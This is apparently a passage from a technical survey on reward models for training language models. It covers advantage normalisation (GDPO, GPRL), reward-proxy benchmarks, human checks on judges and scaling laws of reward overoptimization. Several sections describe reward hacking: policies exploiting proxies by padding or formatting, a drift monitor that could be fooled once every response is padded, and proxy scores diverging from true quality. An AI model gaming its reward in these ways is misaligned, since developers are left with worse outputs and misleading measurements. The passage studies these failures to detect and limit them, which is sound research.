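| Judge's probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 |
| Judge, wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 |
| Judge, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 |
| Judge, wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 |

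Counting wins is clearly a better way to use the judge than using its probabilities. The comparison with the scalar model is less controlled, because both models learned from the same HelpSteer3 preferences but only the judge saw the raters' written reasons. Turning the scalar model's scores into win counts as well would show how much of the gain comes from the ranking and how much from the judge.

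Win counts within a group mostly don't reflect how much better one response is than another, although Wang and colleagues say they do. Four responses ranked without ties always get 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the best is far ahead or all four are nearly equal. Comparing responses with anchors can show a larger gap, since one response might beat seven of eight anchors and another only two. But anchors don't always reduce the number of comparisons, because comparing eight responses with eight anchors takes 64. And if the policy improves until it beats every anchor, all its responses will tie.

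### Normalising before adding

GRPO discards the size of the gap between totals, so its advantages can also fail to show how many qualities a response won on. In a group of two, response B gets an advantage of +1 and response A gets −1 whether B wins on both correctness and format or wins on correctness and ties on format.

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them together. B then gets +1 for winning on one quality and +2 for winning on both. A second normalisation across the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards. GDPO raised accuracy by up to 6.3% over GRPO on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. These tests used rewards that a program can check. Learned scores are noisier, and separate normalisation can magnify the noise.

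*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how criteria with equal weights can have unequal influence. A judge often gives a continuous score for its confidence that a response meets each criterion. The paper defines a criterion's gain as the average score of responses that truly meet it minus the average score of those that don't. If one criterion has a gain of 4 and another a gain of 1, the first has four times the influence even when their weights are equal.

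Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain made the rankings worse. With a 7B Mistral judge, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though the rescaling used the true labels. A small gain often means that the judge fails to detect whether a response meets the criterion, and dividing by the gain enlarges the judge's errors. Replacing the scores with yes-or-no verdicts lowered the share to 31.4%, largely because many responses then tied. Fan and colleagues instead limit how far any one criterion can separate two responses.

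### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) applies separate normalisation to GPM. Its method, GPRL, uses a GPM with three dimensions, each a pair of numbers in the response's embedding. The dimensions are unlabelled, but the researchers describe them as roughly helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness.

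For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses. On each dimension, GPRL compares every response with the other seven and averages the results. It then normalises these averages within the group and adds them up:

A(i) = λ(1) × A(i, 1) + λ(2) × A(i, 2) + λ(3) × A(i, 3)

A(i, l) is response i's normalised score on dimension l, and λ(l) is that dimension's weight. GPM can set the weights according to the prompt, but the main experiments set all three to 1. The weighted sum of these scores replaces the ordinary advantage in GRPO's update.

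The averaging discards the cycles that motivated GPM. If a group consisted of three responses in a symmetric cycle, each would win one comparison and lose the other by the same amount, so all three would average zero.

The normalisation can change which response comes first. Here is an invented example with four responses and two dimensions:

| Response | Verbosity | Accuracy | Sum of raw scores | Sum after normalising |
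|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.04 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.45 |
| C | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.16 | 0.55 |
| D | −0.60 | −0.04 | −0.64 | −2.34 |

By raw sum, A, the most verbose response, ranks first. After normalisation, the small differences in accuracy count as much as the large ones in verbosity, and B ranks first. That is an improvement if the accuracy scores are reliable, but if a gap of 0.08 is noise, GPRL gives that noise half the total weight.

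Umer and colleagues trained an 8B Llama policy for three epochs and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. After correction for length, the GPRL policy won 56.5% of comparisons, against 41.9% for a GRPO policy whose scalar reward model had the same size and training data. The GPRL policy also did better on Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and WildBench. The scalar policy peaked before the third epoch and then got worse.

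GPM alone can't explain the gain. Under two self-play methods, SPPO and GPO, it did worse than the scalar model every time:

| Training method | Scalar, 2B | GPM, 2B | Scalar, 8B | GPM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 40.01 | 36.06 | 42.55 | 39.45 |
| GPO | 42.21 | 37.74 | 40.37 | 38.98 |
| GRPO (scalar) or GPRL (GPM) | 39.87 | 51.08 | 41.92 | 56.51 |

GPRL avoided the drift towards long answers that GPM policies show under self-play. Its policy gave shorter answers than any other policy in the comparison that learned from a reward model.

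When Umer and colleagues divided all three dimensions by one shared standard deviation instead of normalising each separately, the win rate fell from 56.5% to 52.3%. With equal weights, using a shared standard deviation is equivalent to adding the three raw scores, except for how strongly each group counts. A plain sum of GPM's dimensions therefore kept about ten of the 14.6 points by which GPRL beat the scalar model. With only one dimension, GPRL scored 44.2%. Most of the improvement seems to come from using more dimensions, and a smaller part from normalising each one separately. This split is approximate because the run with the shared standard deviation still used GPRL's drift controller, which can change the weights during training.

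### Does structure reject an exploit?

Umer and colleagues also give a proof that GPRL resists policies that exploit a single dimension. Suppose a padded response is 2 points better than a balanced one on verbosity, but 1.5 points worse on both accuracy and safety. With equal weights, the padded response is 1 point worse overall (2 − 3 = −1), so GPRL favours the balanced one. Under the proof, this happens whenever the weighted losses on the other dimensions outweigh the weighted gain on the exploited one.

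They contrast this with any scalar reward that scores the padded response higher. GRPO always favours the padded response under such a reward, but only because the comparison assumes that the reward already scores it higher. A scalar reward equal to the sum of the three dimensions would also put the padded response 1 point behind. If verbosity had twice the weight of the other dimensions, the difference would be 4 − 3 = +1, and GPRL would also favour the padded response. Whether the exploit succeeds depends on the weights, and the proof doesn't show that GPRL's weights are better than those inside a scalar model.

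GPRL differs from a fixed sum because it divides each dimension by its spread within the group, so a dimension's influence changes from one group to the next. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that ordinary GRPO can't distinguish two responses whose rewards have the same total, while separate normalisation generally can. The proof doesn't identify the difference between GPRL and a fixed sum, and being able to distinguish two responses doesn't guarantee favouring the better one.

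### Monitoring drift

GPRL's drift monitor checks whether differences between responses are becoming concentrated on one dimension. It calculates each dimension's share of the total variance before normalisation, then uses KL divergence to measure how far the shares have moved from their starting values. If the three shares start out equal, the drift is 0.15 when one grows to 60% and 0.28 when it grows to 70%.

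Once drift passes 0.20, a controller multiplies each dimension's weight by the square root of the ratio of its starting share to its current share, then rescales the weights to average 1. In the second case, the dominant dimension's weight falls to 0.56 and the other two rise to 1.22. The controller also multiplies the KL penalty by 1.5, up to a limit, to slow the policy's movement. It repeats these changes while drift stays above 0.20, then gradually reverses them.

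The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for the 8B GPM:

| Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.74 | 55.92 | 52.84 | 51.46 | 47.82 |
| On | 49.83 | 53.96 | 56.51 | 56.84 | 56.47 |

The controller prevents a large decline in long runs. But without the controller, a developer who stopped after two epochs would get 55.9%, less than a point below the best result with it. The controller's practical advantage is that the developer doesn't need to know when to stop, which would require a trustworthy evaluation during training.

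It is less clear why the controller works. With it off, drift was only 0.11 after three epochs, below the level that would have triggered it. Turning it on still gained 3.7 points, and even a controller with a threshold of 0.40 gained 2.8. Drift may have been higher earlier in training.

The monitor could also respond the wrong way once every response uses an exploit. It measures differences within a group, so it detects padding when some responses are padded and others aren't. If all eight responses become equally padded, the variance in verbosity and its share of the total both shrink. The controller raises the weight of any dimension whose share has fallen below its starting value, so it would give verbosity more weight.

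## Checking a reward proxy against human evaluation

AI judges decided most of the policy comparisons in the previous section, so the winning policies may have learned what another model scores highly, which isn't always what people prefer. People can check a reward proxy by choosing between existing responses, judging single criteria, or comparing policies after training.

| What people judge | What a good result shows | What can still go wrong |
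|---|---|---|
| Which of two existing responses is better | The proxy ranks responses like those in the test set as people do | Training leads the policy to write different kinds of response |
| Whether a response meets one written criterion | The verifier applies that criterion as an expert would | The criterion or its weight is wrong |
| Which of two trained policies answers better | Training on this proxy produced answers that people prefer | Another policy, training method or group of users may give a different result |

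Comparing policies trained on different proxies comes closest to what developers want to know, but each proxy needs a separate training run and separate human votes. Most papers only test proxies on fixed pairs of outputs.

### Fixed pairs and marked answers

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which supplied test scores in earlier sections, includes a test of agreement with human choices. Frick, Li and colleagues built it from 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). The votes came from 6,120 people, who wrote prompts in more than 121 languages and compared responses from 20 chatbots. A reward model's score is the share of pairs, excluding ties, on which it prefers the response the voter chose. Voters followed no guidelines, so the test measures the tastes of the people who use the site. Each pair has only one person's vote, and people disagree enough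 that even the best possible reward model would score well below 100%.

Scores have barely changed since 2024, when the best reward model in Frick and colleagues' tests, Athene-RM-70B, reached 66.6% and a group of AI judges voting together reached 68.6%. In early 2026, Lai, Huang and colleagues' *R-Align* reported 69.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60.4% for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.7%, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily predict Arena votes better.

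*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests correctness instead of taste. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are real, previously unreleased questions people asked chatbots. It covers factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, ties and staying on topic. Outside the ties test, each prompt has one good response among four, so guessing would score 25%.

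Programs check whether responses follow the precise instructions, and the researchers checked every mathematics and safety example by hand. For factual accuracy, two AI models had to agree on which response was right. A high score therefore shows that a reward model can detect errors, but not that it ranks two correct answers as people would.

The ties test uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Suppose a reward model scores "red" at 3.0, "green" at 2.5, "blue" at 1.0 and "brown" at 0.5. It passes one part of the test because every correct answer scores higher than the wrong one. It fails the other part because the gap between the worst correct answer and the wrong one, 0.5, is smaller than the spread among the correct answers, 2.0. A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from "blue" to "red" than from "brown"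 to "blue".

These are four of the leading scores in Malik and colleagues' results from 2025:

| Model | Overall | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B scalar model | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, 72B judge | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 as judge | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 83.7 |

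Skywork, a small scalar model, came first overall, although Gemini was far better at mathematics. Lai and colleagues tested newer models on an easier version that split each group of four responses into three pairs and left out the ties test. GPT-5's chat version led with 93.4% on the pairs. This higher score doesn't show that GPT-5 beats Skywork, because if its errors on the three pairs were independent, it would rank the good response first in about 81% of the groups.

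### Long reports and personal preferences

General benchmarks may be a poor guide to how well a reward model performs on a specialised task. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on 331 sets, each containing two to four research reports of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 78.9%, while the best scalar model averaged 63.8%. AI judges did about 25 to 28 points better when they compared reports directly than when they scored each one separately, partly because so many of their separate scores were 80 or 85.

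Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini graded the reports to set the answers counted as correct, and PhD holders and PhD students then removed sets where they completely disagreed with the grades. Part of the judges' lead may therefore come from grading in a similar way to those two models. The judges had not seen the rubric, and Liu and colleagues traced 63.5% of the 52 mistakes they examined to judging a report on features outside it.

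*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tests whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met the user's personal criteria (the chosen response) and one that avoided them (the rejected response). Human raters gave both kinds good marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, though the chosen responses scored somewhat higher. On the personal criteria, the chosen responses averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

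The best model, again Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right response in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. When given the user's criteria, it was right 98% to 99% of the time. Most of the difficulty is therefore in identifying what the user wants, and the standard test includes no information about the user. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made the general reward models less accurate. Using another model to infer likely criteria from those questions generally worked better.

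### Experts on single criteria

When the proxy is a rubric, people can check each of the grader's verdicts. For HealthBench, physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 responses, each on whether a response met one of 34 general criteria. Agreement is usually measured by macro-F1. For "met" verdicts, F1 combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physicians confirm with the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also gives. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 for "not met" verdicts. If 90% of responses met a criterion and a grader always answered "met", its accuracy would be 90% but its macro-F1 only 0.47.

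*HealthBench* reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for its grader, GPT-4.1. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on 3,000 of HealthBench's responses and got 0.707.

Whether 0.71 is good depends on how often physicians agree with one another. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese medicine and had two physicians judge a response to each. The two agreed on 75.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. On a subset of the conversations, automated graders scored 0.67 against the HealthBench physicians' verdicts, compared with 0.73 between physicians.

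The graders did much better against verdicts that physicians had discussed and settled. Qwen3.8-27B, answering without a reasoning step, reached 0.85, the same as Claude Opus 5.5, while GPT-6.1-Sol reached 0.80. The language, criteria and responses also differed from those in HealthBench, but disagreement between individual physicians probably explains part of the lower score there. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found a similar pattern. Its grader reached 0.93 against the majority of three physicians. Individual physicians averaged 0.90 against a reference built from their colleagues' verdicts, but the paper cautions against concluding from this that automated grading is better.

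An average can hide criteria that the grader applies badly. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and argues for checking each criterion separately. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 verdicts each. The hardest cases were often plausible answers that left important details unstated, such as when to seek emergency care.

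A score can also be wrong because the criterion is bad, even when the grader applies it correctly. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench rubric that deducted 10 points for advising a patient to skip or split antidepressant doses without consulting a psychiatrist, but awarded 7 points for much the same advice. Another rubric penalised a response for telling a caller to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions. RubricBench likewise traced more of its judges' errors to the criteria than to the judges.

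### Benchmark scores and training results

Frick and colleagues went further than most by asking people to judge policies trained with the reward models. They used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. For each of 8,000 prompts, the original model generated 16 responses. The response the reward model scored highest became the chosen one, and a response at a randomly selected rank became the rejected one. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 blind votes on these policies and three unmodified Llama models.

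The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216 on the Arena's scale, against 1178 for the starting policy. A 38-point gap means winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine trained policies scored slightly below the starting one, including the policy trained with the largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters. Each policy received about 2,000 votes, which gave its score a margin of error of roughly 10 points. Those four policies may therefore not have got worse, but training on their reward models evidently helped little.

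Label accuracy on PPE's human choices predicted these results better than any other measure Frick and colleagues tried, with a correlation of up to 0.77. A reward model's accuracy in ranking the 20 chatbots had almost no predictive value for these results, perhaps because a ranking averages over many prompts while DPO learns from individual pairs. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

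A reward model's performance on its weakest categories predicted the results slightly better than its average performance, with a correlation of 0.80. This makes sense if training exploits whatever the reward model judges badly. But all these figures come from just nine reward models. With so few, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and picking the best of many measures makes the result look stronger than it is.

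Malik and colleagues got a different result with PPO. They trained policies from the same starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, using 17 reward models, and averaged each policy's scores on nine benchmark tasks. They also used the reward models to pick the best of 16 responses. The table shows some of the results. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they are not comparable with each other.

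| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy, highest score | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Matched, lower score | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Matched, weak | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Matched, below chance | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, different training data | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

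The starting policy averaged 54.1 on the evaluation tasks. PPO with eight matched reward models, which scored from 55.5 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, produced policies that averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score of the eight. A ninth reward model scored 49.8 on the benchmark and produced a policy that averaged 60.2. The benchmark could therefore be used to identify bad reward models but not to choose among decent ones. DPO on the same preference data gave 60.3, so this policy may have had little more to gain on these tasks. The tasks measure skills such as mathematics and following instructions, and human raters might have seen differences that the tasks don't measure.

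For best-of-N, by contrast, benchmark scores were useful across the whole range. RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results across 113 reward models.

### Reward models from another lineage

The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, yet PPO with them gained at most 2.3 points. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, Tulu 3 8B. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both started from the Llama 3.1 base model, but different teams post-trained them. Repeating the runs with a weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap.

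Different training prompts caused a smaller loss. Two reward models built on Tulu but trained only on Skywork's preference data gave 57.0 and 58.5, although both scored above 65 on RewardBench 2.

These experiments don't establish why lineage matters. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, but the Llama-based reward models were very good at choosing among the Tulu policy's initial responses. Problems appeared only when PPO moved the policy away from those responses. Frick and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their DPO training also used only the starting policy's responses, and the policy trained with a reward model from the unrelated InternLM2 family scored 1204, compared with 1176 for the one trained with a Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B. As Malik and colleagues advise, a developer who plans to use PPO should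 therefore apply a leading reward model's training recipe to a model from the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the leading model itself.

Ma and colleagues report that their personalised benchmark also predicts training results, but the evidence is weak. They compared six scalar reward models by training a half-billion-parameter Qwen policy and having a larger Qwen model grade its answers against each user's criteria. The rank correlation with benchmark accuracy was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two older benchmarks did worse. With only six models, however, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy, about 54%, produced the second-best policy under both methods.

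### Equal accuracy, different reasons

Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B, a specialised judge, with Qwen3-14B, a general model prompted to judge. The two look interchangeable on ordinary benchmarks.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy, HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Label accuracy, RewardBench 2 in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Label accuracy, PPE human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% |
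| Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, PPE | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, each provided the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy with PPO. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's response with a reference response that another model had written beforehand. The policy received +1 for winning and −1 otherwise, and −1 for a response that was much longer than the reference. The reward rose steadily with both judges. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside benchmarks, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

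Lai and colleagues think the difference comes from the judges' reasons. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgments can learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

A verdict counts as sound only if it picks the right response for a reason that matches a reference explanation. RRM-32B picks the right response 74.7% of the time on HelpSteer3, but 59% of those correct verdicts give reasons that don't match the reference, so its sound accuracy is 30.6%, compared with 44.5% for Qwen3-14B. Across seven judges, ordinary label accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated with the trained policy's benchmark average at 0.37, while sound accuracy correlated at 0.95. The other two test sets showed the same pattern.

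The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. For the other six judges, the recalculated correlations are 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for sound accuracy. Label accuracy was therefore a fairly good guide except for RRM-32B, which failed badly. Developers most need a warning about judges like that, but one case can't show how often checking a judge's reasons would provide it.

Lai and colleagues then trained judges to give better reasons. Their method, R-Align, rewards a judge only when its verdict is right and its reason matches the reference. They trained the comparison judges on the same pairs but rewarded them for the verdict alone.

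| Judge | Label accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons | Trained policy's benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, prompt only | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| 14B, prompt only | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

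The policy averaged 53.9 before training. After training, its average was about two points higher with an R-Align judge than with a judge trained on verdicts alone, at both judge sizes. However, with the 8B R-Align judge, the policy's score for following precise instructions fell from 32.0 to 26.9. Training the 14B judge on verdicts alone raised its label accuracy but made its reasons worse, which ordinary accuracy tests would not have detected.

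Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons. For HelpSteer3, it summarised the raters' own comments. For the other two test sets, it was shown which response had won and wrote a justification. When it judges PPE pairs on its own, it agrees with only 62.7% of the human choices, so many of its PPE justifications support choices it would not have made.

Gemini 3 Pro also graded whether the reasons matched, and it marked only 1.6% to 5.6% of its own correct verdicts as badly reasoned. People checked 53 of its decisions about Qwen3-14B and largely agreed with them (an F1 of 0.90), but the measure may still partly reflect similarity to Gemini. People did not judge the trained policies, so R-Align's two-point gain was measured only on benchmarks, some of which use AI judges.

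### A testing procedure

A developer choosing between two reward proxies could combine these checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Collect prompts from the intended use and have the current policy answer them. Pairs written by other chatbots test the proxy on responses it may never see in training.
2. Have at least three people judge each pair without seeing the proxy's verdict. Report label accuracy for each kind of prompt as well as the average, and look hardest at the lowest figure.
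3. For a rubric, have experts look for contradictory or reversed criteria before they check the verifier's verdicts. Then measure agreement on each criterion separately. About 250 verdicts give a margin of error of five points when agreement is near 80%.
4. For a judge that explains itself, have people read a random sample of its correct verdicts and mark the ones with bad reasons.
5. Train the same policy on each proxy that passes, with the same prompts and settings. Include a scalar reward model trained on the same preferences.
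6. Have new raters compare the trained policies with each other and with the starting policy, on new prompts and without knowing which is which. Keep these votes out of all later training, so that they remain a usable reference reward.

The number of pairs needed in the second step depends on how often the proxies disagree. Let d be the difference in accuracy to detect and D the share of pairs on which exactly one proxy is right. If both proxies judge the same pairs, the number needed is roughly

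n = 7.85 × D / d²

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a difference of three points, d is 0.03:

| Comparison | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Same pairs, exactly one proxy right on 10% of them | 870 pairs |
| Same pairs, exactly one proxy right on 20% of them | 1,740 pairs |
| Same pairs, exactly one proxy right on 30% of them | 2,620 pairs |
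| Different pairs for each proxy, 75% against 78% accuracy | 3,130 pairs each |
| People choosing between two policies, 53% against 47% | 2,180 votes |

Many published comparisons are too small to reliably detect a small difference in accuracy between two models. If exactly one of the models is right on 20% of the pairs, the 160 pairs of research reports in DeepResearch RewardBench are only enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points or more. PPE's 16,038 pairs are more than enough to detect smaller differences.

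The votes in the last row should come from different prompts, because ten votes on the same two answers give little information about how the policies handle other questions. Ties don't count towards the total, so if raters call a tie 20% of the time, the test needs about 2,700 comparisons. With only 500 votes, the better policy would have to win about 56% of the time for the test to reliably detect the difference. A second training run with the same proxy could also turn out differently, and more votes can't measure that variation, so a developer should repeat the training at least once before crediting the proxy with a three-point gain.

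## Measuring reward hacking during training

Comparing only finished policies can miss reward hacking, because a policy that improved and then got worse may end up as good as one that improved slowly. To catch hacking during training, researchers save the policy at regular intervals, score its responses with both the reward proxy and a reference reward, and look for the point where the two scores diverge. Paying people to judge every saved policy would be very expensive, so the reference reward in these studies is nearly always another model.

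### The curve for scalar reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the pattern for this work in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained scalar reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised a policy against each smaller model, using either best-of-N or PPO, and recorded the large model's score throughout.

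The reference reward rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the curves:

best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d)

PPO: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

R is the gain in reference reward. The constant α mostly sets how steeply it rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. Best-of-N has a known divergence, ln N − (N − 1)/N, so its curve is easy to work out. These are the results for invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2:

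| N | KL divergence | d | Gain in reference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Increasing N from 1,000 to 60,000 samples here raises the chosen answers' proxy scores but makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted their later results up to N = 60,000.

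One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model picked "A sponge" from ten samples, but from 100 samples it picked a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower reference score.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Selecting for a high score then raises true quality, on average, by half as much as it raises the score. For true quality to fall, the proxy has to be systematically wrong about the responses that optimisation finds, for example by rewarding padding.

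Larger reward models delayed the fall in reference reward and raised its peak. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Policy size mattered little. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its reference reward peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty did not improve the reference reward at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

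Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for PPO also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the reference.

### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

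attainable gain ≈ σ × √(2 × min(ln M, K))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and σ measures how much responses vary in quality. The smaller of ln M and K sets the limit. (The full version multiplies M by the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.)

Both halves of the proof use the fact that the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies about σ × √(2 ln n) above the average. Picking the best of n responses produces a divergence of about ln n, which gives the limit set by K. The data set a second limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and if nothing is known about the others, no policy can expect to do better than the best of those 2M. M comparisons are also enough to rank √(2M) responses completely by comparing every pair. Choosing the best of these achieves about 70% of the upper limit, so the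 proof establishes the shape of the law but not its exact size.

The theory assumes that the qualities of different responses are independent draws from the same bell curve, and that the developer picks which pairs to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Comparing two responses then gives no information about a third, whereas a real reward model is useful because it generalises. The upper limit holds however the developer uses the comparisons, so under these assumptions a structured proxy couldn't beat a scalar one trained on the same choices. In practice, a rubric or a judge can draw on knowledge from pretraining, but so can a scalar model built on a language model.

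Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and scalar proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, sampled 600 responses to each and paired them to get 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these, then recorded the highest reference reward that each proxy could reach by best-of-N on 128 new prompts.

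For the smallest proxy, a line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The √(ln M) line explained 97% to 99% in the other settings with noise-free labels, and 95% to 96% when the researchers added realistic noise, which flipped about a third of the labels. A line in ln M fit almost as well in every setting except the smallest proxy with noisy labels, where it fit slightly better. Because each fit used ten models, the results are much stronger evidence that returns diminish steeply than they are for the exact curve.

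Where data is the limit, buying more comparisons raises the attainable gain only slightly. The natural logarithm of 300,000 is 12.61 and that of 600,000 is 13.30. The square root of their ratio is 1.027, so doubling 300,000 comparisons raises the attainable gain by 2.7%. A 10% rise would take about 4.2 million comparisons, or 14 times as many. These percentages leave out a constant in the fitted lines, which would change them. Whatever the constant, the fit implies that doubling from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons adds about 9% of the improvement from 600 to 300,000.

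This conclusion could depend on how the team added data. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Preference datasets such as HelpSteer3 spread their comparisons over far more prompts, and 300,000 comparisons on 300,000 prompts might be considerably more useful than the same number on 1,000. The team also used only best-of-N and a reweighting of existing responses that imitates KL-penalised training, without training a policy.

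The formula has no downturn either. Once K exceeds ln M, the attainable gain stays flat, because the theory is for a proxy that makes the best possible use of the data. Real proxies score some responses too highly, and a policy that keeps moving towards those responses gets worse.

### Judges that reason before the verdict

Generative reward models follow the same rise and fall, and a more accurate judge can have a steeper fall. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose between short stories. Some answered directly, and others learned through GRPO to reason first. The reference was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. Each smaller judge then supplied the preferences for training a policy with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare.

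The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak score on the reference. The average lead was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, while those trained with direct judges lost 60.

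In one run, a policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 points but ended at 501. A policy trained with a far less accurate, off-the-shelf version of the same judge ended at 542. Stopping the judge's training early also helped, as a version saved at 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the same judge at 82.3%.

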